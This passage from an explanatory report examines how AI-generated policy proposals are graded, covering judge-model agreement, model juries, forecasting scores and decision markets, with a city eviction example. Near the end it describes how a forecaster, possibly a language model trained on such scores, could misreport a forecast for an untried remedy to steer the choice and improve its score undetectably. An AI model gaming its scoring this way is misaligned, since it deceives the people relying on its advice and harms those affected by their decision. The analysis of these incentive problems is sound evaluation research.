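The evaluator could instead ask the model to estimate the spread of expert opinion, and score it on the summed squared differences from the actual spread. A model that predicts a 50–50 split is off by 0.1 on each remedy and gets a penalty of 0.02. One that predicts everyone would choose A gets a penalty of 0.32. This rewards a model for identifying contested questions, which would be useful to the city. But it measures how well the model predicts expert opinion, and a model could score perfectly without being able to identify which remedy prevents more evictions. The spread is also uncertain with only ten experts, since a six-to-four split for A could easily come from a profession in which most people prefer B.

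Reporting by school of thought keeps the most information. The city can see that both groups find B tolerable, that one group rejects A, and what they disagree about. If the schools differ over how many tenants have a legal defence, the city can check a sample of court files. If they differ over values, the council can decide. The evaluator has to define the schools by the experts' reasons, preferably before they see the proposals. Sorting experts by their marks would produce unanimous schools even if the marks were random.

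Developers may dislike this treatment because it doesn't yield a single number for ranking models. They could publish one score per school, which is probably the best default for a contested remedy and would also show whether a model consistently pleases one school but not the other.

### Agreement that comes from the form

If a city gives graders a tighter rubric, they may agree more often, but the rubric can hide differences in their judgment. In the public-comment study described earlier, four language models sorted 1,260 comments on a food-assistance rule. When the models chose their own themes, the four of them produced at least three different themes for 78.3% of the comments, and all four agreed on only 1.4%. With the experts' list of 17 categories, the share of comments with at least three different themes fell to 12.4%, and the share on which all four agreed rose to 29.9%.

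Some of that change is arithmetic, because the models had been using between about 140 and 240 themes each and were bound to agree more often with only 15 or 16. They still split between two categories on another 49% of comments, and they matched human labels for the theme only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues think the list merely suppressed the disagreement, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. One test would be to let each model mark every category that fits. If the models then marked several for the same comment, the single-category form had left out some of their judgments.

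In the study by Najera and colleagues, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, looked at the models' labels, and then changed 21 of their own. Twelve of the new labels matched themes the models had raised, and nine introduced themes that neither the annotator nor the models had raised. With only one annotator, this doesn't show that the revised labels were better, but it suggests that showing graders a disagreement can be more productive than designing a form that prevents it.

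Judge models can agree for similarly shallow reasons. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at only 0.72. The second figure is the relevant one for a city comparing two proposals.

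The researchers then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using output from two of the models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when all the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria under them. Song and colleagues call the consensus an illusion and conclude that the rubric's structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement.

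Judges who assess different qualities ought to give different scores, and shared headings get them to assess the same ones. But because a shared rubric can itself raise agreement, evaluators can't take high agreement under one as independent confirmation that a proposal is good.

Graders can agree because they have all missed the same problem. In one example, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China, which a 2021 policy had banned. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the researchers told the judges to recall relevant knowledge and write a rubric before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave a 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The scores diverged because two judges had noticed the ban. Likewise, three housing experts who have never heard of the eight-week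 payment delay may agree perfectly about remedy A.

Across the tasks, this procedure reduced agreement by 21% to 34%. Song and colleagues argue that the evaluation became more substantive, but they had no human scores to compare it with, so some of the new disagreement may be noise. They also report that the judges agreed less about the better models' writing. This may be partly because correlations tend to shrink when the pieces are all of similar quality, the same effect that lowers kappa when nearly everything passes.

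### What a jury of models adds

Because one judge model can miss a ban on the whole business, an obvious response is to have several vote. Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

In practice, they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information, using the formula

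effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The jury was right 72.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings that were scored as wrong, because the people who made the answer key often disagreed too.

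Juries can still be useful despite Kohli's results, because finding the best judge requires an answer key, and a city grading contested remedies doesn't have one. A jury at least keeps the city from relying entirely on a bad judge. Kohli notes that a 2024 study favourable to juries compared them with the average judge, which is closer to what a city would get if it picked one blindly.

Choosing more accurate judges, or judges from different companies, doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. Ten judges built from five small open models were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, averaging 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Strong models from different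 companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

Mixing strong and weak judges raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 but did not always make the verdict more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed jury was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. On the other, the mixed jury did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A city should not pick a jury by its effective votes alone, since weak judges can raise that number by making independent mistakes.

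Shared errors also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. If ten judges each grade 100 pairs of proposals, the evaluator has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of their samples from one category of questions when they treated every vote as independent evidence, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. On two other categories, how they counted made almost no difference.

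All these calculations require knowing which votes were wrong. For contested remedies, the city could estimate its jury's shared errors by inserting faults into some proposals, such as a payment date after the hearing. It would then count how often all the judges miss the same fault, though this would cover only the faults somebody thought to insert.

How a jury combines its scores also matters. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm and used the median score for each. The strictest juror's average score was more than twice the most lenient one's. Yet their scores were the most closely correlated of any pair (0.53), so they differed partly in their standards and less in which answers they rated as worse. The most lenient juror was also the model that had written the answers, which is a good reason to keep a proposal's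 author off the jury.

The median stops one harsh juror from deciding the result, which Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa present as a strength, but it also stops one well-informed juror from doing so. One model was especially sensitive to privacy harms, scoring them at 2.3 times the jury's average, yet privacy led to only one critical verdict in the whole set. We can't tell from the study whether that model was oversensitive or the others were missing something. If four judges give remedy A a high mark and the fifth gives it a low one because of the payment delay, the median will be high. The city would do better to have someone read the fifth judge's reason and phone the grant office.

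## Scoring forecasts of a remedy's effect against experiments

A forecast of a remedy's effect is easier to check than a panel's rating. If a panel gives remedy A (rent grants) a 4 out of 5, nobody can check later whether the 4 was right. But if the model predicts how much A will lower the eviction rate and the city then runs an experiment, graders can compare the predicted effect with the measured one without asking for another opinion.

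### Turning a proposal into a forecast

"Rent grants will substantially reduce evictions" is compatible with almost any result. A forecast that graders can score has to name the population, the outcome, the date, the comparison, the expected effect and a range. For A, it might read:

> Among tenants whose landlords file an eviction case in the first half of next year, those offered a grant will be 8 percentage points less likely to lose their homes within six months than those not offered one, with an 80% chance that the difference is between 4 and 12 points.

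The units matter. In the invented city, 40% of 4,000 filings end in eviction, so a cut of 8 percentage points would prevent 320 evictions a year, while a cut of 8% would prevent 128. The forecast is also about the offer of a grant, so if only half the tenants accept, the offer will have about half the effect that a grant has on the people who receive one.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest estimating a realistic average effect by first considering how the effect varies from person to person. Grants can't prevent evictions among the 60% of tenants who would have kept their homes anyway, so an average effect of 8 percentage points means keeping 320 of the other 1,600 households in their homes. If only 400 of those owe little enough for a grant to clear the debt, the grants would have to work for four in five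 of them, which is hard to believe if the money usually arrives after the hearing.

The form used to collect forecasts also affects them somewhat. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied the form for three planned studies. Most changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider they answered on had wider bounds.

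### Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a trial of A will find a cut of at least 4 points, the usual choice is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

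Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If graders used the plain distance between p and o, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

For ranges, graders can use the interval score. With an 80% range it is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

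The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range, here 0.2. Again, lower is better. Suppose the trial finds that A cut evictions by 3 points:

| 80% range | Score if the trial finds 3 | Score if it finds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 2 + 70 = 72 |

The model's range of 4 to 12 misses the trial result by one point and scores 18, which is worse than the score for the wider range of 0 to 10. If the result had been 8, the narrower range would have scored better.

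The multiplier of 10 makes the score proper. Lowering the bottom of the range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes up to 10 if the result falls below the original bottom. This reduces the expected penalty as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a result below the range. The same holds at the top, so the forecaster does best by leaving a 10% chance of a result beyond each end. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes the score as rewarding ranges that are as short as possible while still containing the outcome as often as they should.

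The interval score ignores the central forecast of 8, which graders can score by its squared error, (8 − 3)² = 25.

A single score of 18 is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts, because a well-calibrated 80% range misses one time in five. The trial's result is also uncertain. Even if the city randomised all 4,000 cases and offered grants in half of them, the 95% interval around a result of 3 would run from about 0 to 6, which includes the bottom of the model's range. Graders need many forecasts across many trials to tell whether a model forecasts poorly or was unlucky.

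### How well people forecast experiments

The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of study results before the results come out. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect.

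Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate. Some people did well across many studies. A city that wants forecasts about A should therefore look for people with a good record before it looks for housing specialists. Local knowledge is still useful, since anyone who knows about the grant office's eight-week delay has an advantage that expertise in a field doesn't provide.

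Expertise did seem to help in another setting. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to forecast monthly trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average the teams did no better than simple statistical models or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public, but teams with expertise in the topic were more accurate. Forecasting a trend doesn't require estimating what a remedy would change, so the platform's results are the better guide for A.

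People's forecasts were much less accurate in the 2021 gym megastudy, a large experiment that tested many interventions at once on the same population and outcome. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective one offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

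Impartial judges, including academics and behavioural science practitioners, had forecast the effects. Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, quotes the paper's findings that the forecasts had no robust correlation with the results and were "9.1 times too optimistic". A forecast of 9.1 times the true effect is off by 8.1 times that effect, while a forecast of zero is off by only the effect itself. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the forecasts of 90 practitioners with the rule of always predicting zero and concluded that the rule did at least as well.

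The evidence that forecasters overestimated the effects is stronger than the evidence that they could not rank the programmes. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each judge forecast only three programmes, so each programme received about 17 forecasts from lay people, nine from public health academics and five from practitioners. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.32 visits a week, but all the programmes' effects lay between roughly zero and 0.4, so even a perfect forecaster would have had trouble demonstrating an ability to rank them.

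Collins also describes a later megastudy of 22 messages about vaccination, in which the judges forecast the result for every message. Lay people's forecasts correlated at 0.6 with the results. The scientists who had designed the messages made forecasts that didn't correlate with the results and underestimated the average benefit by about 25%. Neither group picked the best message. So people don't always overestimate effects, and a city can't correct its panel's forecasts by dividing them by nine.

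Choosing between A and B (free lawyers) also requires ranking them, and expertise may help less with that than with estimating the size of their effects. DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group beat non-experts at forecasting experimental results, but not at ranking the treatments.

### How well models forecast experiments

Researchers have tried two ways of getting forecasts from models. One is to have a model play many people, some who get the treatment and some who don't, and compare the two groups' answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4, now an old model, for 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Their working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and actual effects.

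The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and its correlations stayed high for studies that were not public before its training cutoff. The correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy compares many remedies for one problem, which is closer to what the city wants, so this weaker result is probably more relevant.

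GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes, which correlation doesn't measure. If three remedies cut evictions by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 8, 16 and 24 correlate perfectly with the results. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 of the effects and found that GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When they scaled its forecasts down by a factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower. The original forecasts therefore contained most of the useful information, but correcting their scale required past results.

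Shao and colleagues also examined when a simulated effect "matches" a real one, counting a match when the evidence rules out a difference of more than 0.20 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between outcomes on different scales. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. Always predicting zero matched 72, because many of the real effects were small, and 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches were among those 72. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 could predict which treatments worked, since a simulation that didn't respond to the treatments would be expected to get only about 1.6 of them by chance.

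The second way is to ask the model for the effect directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no web access and gave an expected effect and a range for each question, such as how much an offer would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something.

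GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out from May 2026 onwards. The comparison in the table predicts each paper's effects from the average effect in the other papers:

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average of other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040. With an eviction rate of 40%, one standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 49 percentage points. Astra's median error would then correspond to about 2.6 points, or roughly 100 evictions a year. In one of the earlier examples, A would prevent 250 evictions and B 200. A forecaster with errors this large couldn't reliably tell which would prevent more, unless its errors for A and B were similar enough to cancel.

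Some of the measured error is sampling error in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract it, Astra's mean squared error fell from 0.024 to 0.015. Astra's lead over other models was small. On the same 862 questions, its error was 0.0213 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.0226. Those questions came from 21 papers, so they are much less evidence than 862 separate trials would be, though leaving out any one paper kept Astra's error between 0.018 and 0.022.

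The models' 80% ranges may be the more useful result. They contained the trial's result between 75% and 83% of the time, except for those of GPT-5.1, the oldest model, which did so 65% of the time. Wider ranges also went with larger errors, so the models' stated uncertainty was informative. On the prediction platform, by contrast, higher confidence was a sign that a person's forecast might be less accurate. But Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with people forecasting the same trials, so the study can't show whether the models would have beaten the platform's forecasters.

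Researchers have compared models with people more directly at forecasting future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and databases. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

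The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, though the company sells superforecasters' services. Dominus (2026) adds in *The copier line* that entrants receive the market's price along with each market question. By August, 442 of the 527 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it.

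Even undisputed parity in forecasting would show little about how well a system can judge remedies, because a system could correctly predict how many evictions the city will have after adopting A without being able to estimate how many the grants prevented.

### Realistic answers are not accurate effects

A city with no trial to learn from could simulate its tenants and check their answers against a survey of real tenants, but a close match would not show that the simulation gets the effect of a grant right. The simulated tenants could match real ones perfectly when nobody gets a grant, and the simulation could still have grants cutting evictions by 15 points when the true figure is 3.

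*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

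The language models' answers differed from those of the real participants by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly matching two ordinary regression models, which were off by 23 to 24. But the language models' estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The comparison is a little unfair because the regressions were trained on real participants' answers, but it still shows that models with similar accuracy on individual answers can differ widely in their accuracy on effects.

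Choosing a prompting method for its realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared the realism of different methods using only participants who had received no message, as a researcher without a trial would have to. Showing the model examples from similar people produced the most realistic answers, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the model reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine, but the realism test wouldn't have consistently picked that method.

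One reason may be that the models linked attitudes and behaviour too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in one model's simulated data. Such a model may predict that a message that changes people's minds will also change what they do. For evictions, it could treat tenants' approval of free lawyers as a sign that they would turn up to court with one.

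All three models were small and old (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so newer ones may have smaller errors. But that wouldn't fix the realism test, because matching people's answers in one condition doesn't show how those answers would change in another. Shao and colleagues found a related problem when they used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate people who learned how many others support action on climate change. The simulated people's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.065 SD, compared with 0.351 SD for real participants, even though the simulation matched the human effect on three of the four measures of intentions.

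Simulated answers have other known weaknesses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models misrepresented differences between groups or changed their answers when researchers reordered the options. None of this is direct evidence against Vivalt's results, which came from asking models to predict effects and comparing the predictions with trial results. Li and Ji's finding is a reason to check any simulation the same way.

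### Leaked results and unusually clear trials

A model can get an excellent score by reproducing a trial result that was in its training data. Many claims that AI systems beat superforecasters are based on questions whose answers were already public, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many of the papers behind these claims acknowledge problems with leaks.

Vivalt took more care than most to prevent leakage. Each model forecast only papers that came out after its reported cutoff, which for Astra was 30 April 2026. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none in the final set but some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so the check seems able to catch at least some leaks. The models still beat the average of other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers,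 starting with those the models had forecast best. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. The safest protection is to record forecasts before a trial has any results, which the city could easily do.

It is less clear whether the forecasts would be as accurate for a typical proposal. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but the main analysis used only 1,459, mostly because the papers reported no usable matching result for the others. The plans were also unusually detailed, and models tended to forecast studies with longer plans more accurately. A two-paragraph proposal for rent grants would give a forecaster much less information. Evaluators could ask for a proposal closer to a trial plan, stating who qualifies, how much they get and when the money arrives.

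### From a trial to a citywide policy

A forecast that matches a trial's result can still be wrong about the policy's effect at full scale. In a trial with 500 tenants, the grant office might pay within three weeks. With 4,000 applicants it might take eight weeks, and most hearings would be over before the money arrived. Landlords who learned that filing a case leads to a grant might also file sooner. B has a similar problem, because a city can probably find lawyers for 500 tenants more easily than for 4,000.

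Results also vary between places. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes a database Vivalt compiled in earlier work, with 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. The new study uses this database to predict each paper's result from other papers on the same kind of programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean was 0.170 SD, or about 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points for an eviction rate of 40%. If housing trials varied as much, the city could have strong results for free lawyers elsewhere and still not know whether B would prevent 100 evictions or 400.

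Astra's median error of 0.053 SD and the 0.093 figure come from different sets of studies, as Vivalt acknowledges, so Astra's much lower error doesn't show that a model can forecast a trial more accurately than a prediction based on earlier trials of the same remedy. A fairer test would give the model the same earlier trials used to calculate the statistical average, then compare how well each predicts the next trial.

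The city should ask for one forecast of the trial and another of the policy at full scale. Officials can use the trial to score only the first. If the two forecasts differ, the forecaster should give the reason, such as payments slowing down, so that officials can look into it before they expand the programme.

### Grading the forecaster or grading the proposal

Evaluators can use these forecasts in two ways, which are easy to confuse. One is to grade a model by how well it forecasts the effects of its own proposals. This penalises a model for overestimating their effects, but it doesn't reward it for proposing anything useful. Suppose a model proposes sending tenants a leaflet and gives an 80% range of 0 to 0.5 points for its effect. The trial finds 0.2, so the interval score is 0.5. The model that proposed A got a worse score, 18, although A prevented 120 evictions a year (3 points) and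 the leaflet prevented eight.

Models trained on that score alone would do best by proposing remedies that predictably do almost nothing. Evaluators can avoid this by having every model forecast the effects of the same list of remedies, including ones it didn't propose, and by reporting the measured effects of each model's own proposals separately. They should also compare each score with that of a simple rule, such as predicting the average effect in past trials, because every model can score well when the trials are easy to predict.

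The other way is to use forecasts as grades for the proposals. If a forecaster with a good record (a person, group or model) estimates that A would cut evictions by 3 points and B by 5, B gets the higher grade. The advantage over a rubric or a panel's marks is that the grade is in units the city cares about and a trial can show it to be wrong. DellaVigna and Vivalt also show how evaluators can correct forecasts by shrinking those that tend to be too high and giving more weight to accurate forecasters.

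Shrinking forecasts matters most when a city picks the best of many proposals. Suppose 20 proposals would each cut evictions by 3 points, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest forecast would be about 8.6 points. The city would choose that proposal expecting 344 fewer evictions a year and get 120 fewer, even though the forecasts as a group were unbiased.

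A forecast's grade also covers only the outcome that was forecast, so any repairs tenants get because of B would need a separate forecast.

The ranges can help the city decide what to test. If the forecasts for A and B are both 3 points, but the range is 2 to 4 for A and −2 to 10 for B, a trial of B is more likely to change the decision. In Vivalt's data, choosing the top tenth of effects by the upper end of the range instead of by the average forecast would have changed between 21% and 40% of the choices, depending on the model. Some of those changes reflect small trials with noisy results rather than unusually promising remedies, so the city shouldn't adopt B just because its range reaches 10. If the city tests only B, it can't score the forecast for A.

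## Scoring forecasts when only one remedy is tried or the result comes late

Cities often adopt a remedy without running a trial. If the city in the eviction example adopts remedy A (rent grants), officials can compare the forecasts for A with what happens, but nobody will find out whether the forecasts for remedy B (free lawyers) were accurate. Forecasters who know this have little reason to be careful about B and may have a reason to lie about it.

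Suppose the city wants fewer than 1,400 evictions next year. It asks a forecaster for the probability of reaching that target under each remedy, and adopts the remedy with the higher probability. The forecaster privately believes the probability is 20% with A and 50% with B. The city uses the Brier score, where lower is better, to score the forecast for the remedy it adopts.

If the forecaster is honest, the city adopts B and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the forecaster claims that B has only a 10% chance, the city adopts A, and the honest forecast of 20% for A has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the lie improves the forecaster's expected score by more than a third, while cutting the city's chance of reaching its target from 50% to 20%. Nobody can detect the lie from the results because the city never tries B.

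A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecaster can't influence which forecast the city scores. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecaster who finds the traffic on one road hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, so the drivers all take a more predictable road, and nobody learns that the announcement was false. A language model trained on such scores could learn to do the same, even if its developers didn't intend it.

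### Decision markets and random choice

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. People bet on what will happen under each option, the decision maker uses the final prices to choose, and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not chosen.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader in a prediction market can expect to gain by steering a company into what the trader believes is the worse investment. In their example, the company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind. The trader then earns nothing, because the market awards points only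 for improving on the previous forecast and the trader left the wind forecast unchanged. If the trader also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always picks an option by a fixed rule, such as taking the one that looks best, no scoring rule can make full honesty the only best strategy. This is because a forecaster is not penalized for being wrong about an option that has no chance of being chosen. For outcomes that are either good or bad, they found a partial solution that leads an expert to reveal the best option and its true probability of a good outcome, but not the probabilities for the other options.

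To get honest forecasts for every option, as Chen and colleagues prove, the decision maker has to give each option some chance of being chosen. One way to score the forecasts is then to divide the score by the chosen option's probability. Suppose A looks better, so the city adopts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The expected score is

0.9 × (score for A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B ÷ 0.1) = score for A + score for B

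This is what the forecaster would expect if the city could try both remedies and add up the scores. The forecaster can still influence which remedy gets the 0.9, but gains nothing by doing so, because the probabilities cancel out. The table applies this to the forecaster who believes that A has a 20% chance and B a 50% chance:

| How the city chooses and scores | Expected score if honest | Expected score after claiming 10% for B |
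|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the better-looking remedy | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Adopts it with probability 0.9, without dividing the score | 0.241 | 0.185 |
| Adopts it with probability 0.9 and divides the score | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Random choice alone doesn't remove the reward for lying, as the middle row shows. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

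The scores are also very noisy. Nine times in ten, the city adopts A after the forecaster lies, and the forecaster's expected score is about 0.18. If the forecaster were honest, the city would usually adopt B, with an expected score of 0.28. Lying worsens the forecaster's score only in the remaining tenth of cases, when the city adopts B and the expected score is 4.1. That risk may not deter a forecaster who gives advice only once, so the method suits evaluators who can average scores over many decisions.

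The larger drawback is that the city sometimes has to adopt the remedy that looks worse. If the honest forecasts are right, adopting A one time in ten lowers the city's chance of reaching its target by three percentage points on average, and by 30 points when A is drawn. In theory any probability above zero works, so the city could adopt A with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, but it would then have to multiply the score by 100 when A is drawn.

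Chen and colleagues also doubt that people would believe the decision maker's promise to choose at random. A council that had told residents B was better would find it hard to adopt A because of a lottery, and forecasters who expected it to back out would have no reason to be honest. (The council can at least leave out remedies it would never accept, such as fining tenants who miss a hearing, by not asking for forecasts about them.)

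*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes avoiding the lottery by asking forecasters about things the decision maker can observe whichever option it picks. The city could ask what share of tenants owe less than the maximum grant and what share have a legal defence, then check the answers against court files. Forecasters couldn't improve their scores by steering the city's choice, but they could answer both questions correctly and still be wrong about how many evictions lawyers prevent.

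*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. If two equally informed forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, neither gains by steering the city towards an easy question, because that helps both equally. But a forecaster who knew more than the rival about A, and no more about B, would still prefer the city to choose A.

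### Paying for a good recommendation

The city could also pay the expert according to how things turn out instead of for accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when an expert both recommends an action and forecasts its result, rewarding the forecast's accuracy can give the expert a reason to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a poor action always leads to the same bad outcome. On a standard accuracy score where higher is better, an expert who forecasts honestly expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for the poor one.

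Their solution amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the eviction example, each share could pay $1 for every eviction below 1,600, with the first share costing $1, the second $2, and so on. An expert who expects B to reduce evictions by 250 would buy 250 shares, since the next one would cost more than the expert expects it to pay, and would expect a profit of about $31,000. If the same expert expects A to reduce evictions by only 200, recommending A would bring an expected profit of about $20,000. The expert therefore recommends B, and the number of shares bought shows how large a reduction the expert expects.

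Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if payments are not to distort an expert's recommendation, the only information about the outcome they can strictly reward the expert for reporting honestly is the expected benefit. So the city can't use this method to get an honest range for B, although a range would help it decide whether to test B first. If several experts take part, the city also has to stop them from betting against the project, since an expert who could might profit from a bad recommendation.

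Paying an expert by results gives them good reason to recommend the better remedy, but the amount paid is a poor measure of how good the recommendation was. If rising wages lower evictions by 150 whatever the city does, the expert's shares pay out for those 150 as well. The extra payout is the same for A and B, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes the expert's advice look better than it was.

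Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have none. The lying forecaster's 20% for A was right and the 10% for B was wrong, so the forecasts were observationally but not counterfactually correct, and a long record of such forecasts would look excellent.

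They also prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even observational correctness when the choice can depend on the forecasts in any way. One of their two remedies is to pay by results and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be worth less than the difference in benefit between the options, or it could change the recommendation. To set it safely, a city would need a reliable lower limit on that difference, which means already knowing a good deal about A and B.

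The other option is to subtract the part of the score that reflects how hard the outcome was to predict. For the Brier score, that part is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. If the city estimates and subtracts it, an honest forecaster expects a score of zero whether the city adopts A or B, and so gains nothing by steering the choice. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each remedy adopted, such as results from comparable districts. And if B has no chance of being adopted, there is still no penalty for a careless forecast about it.

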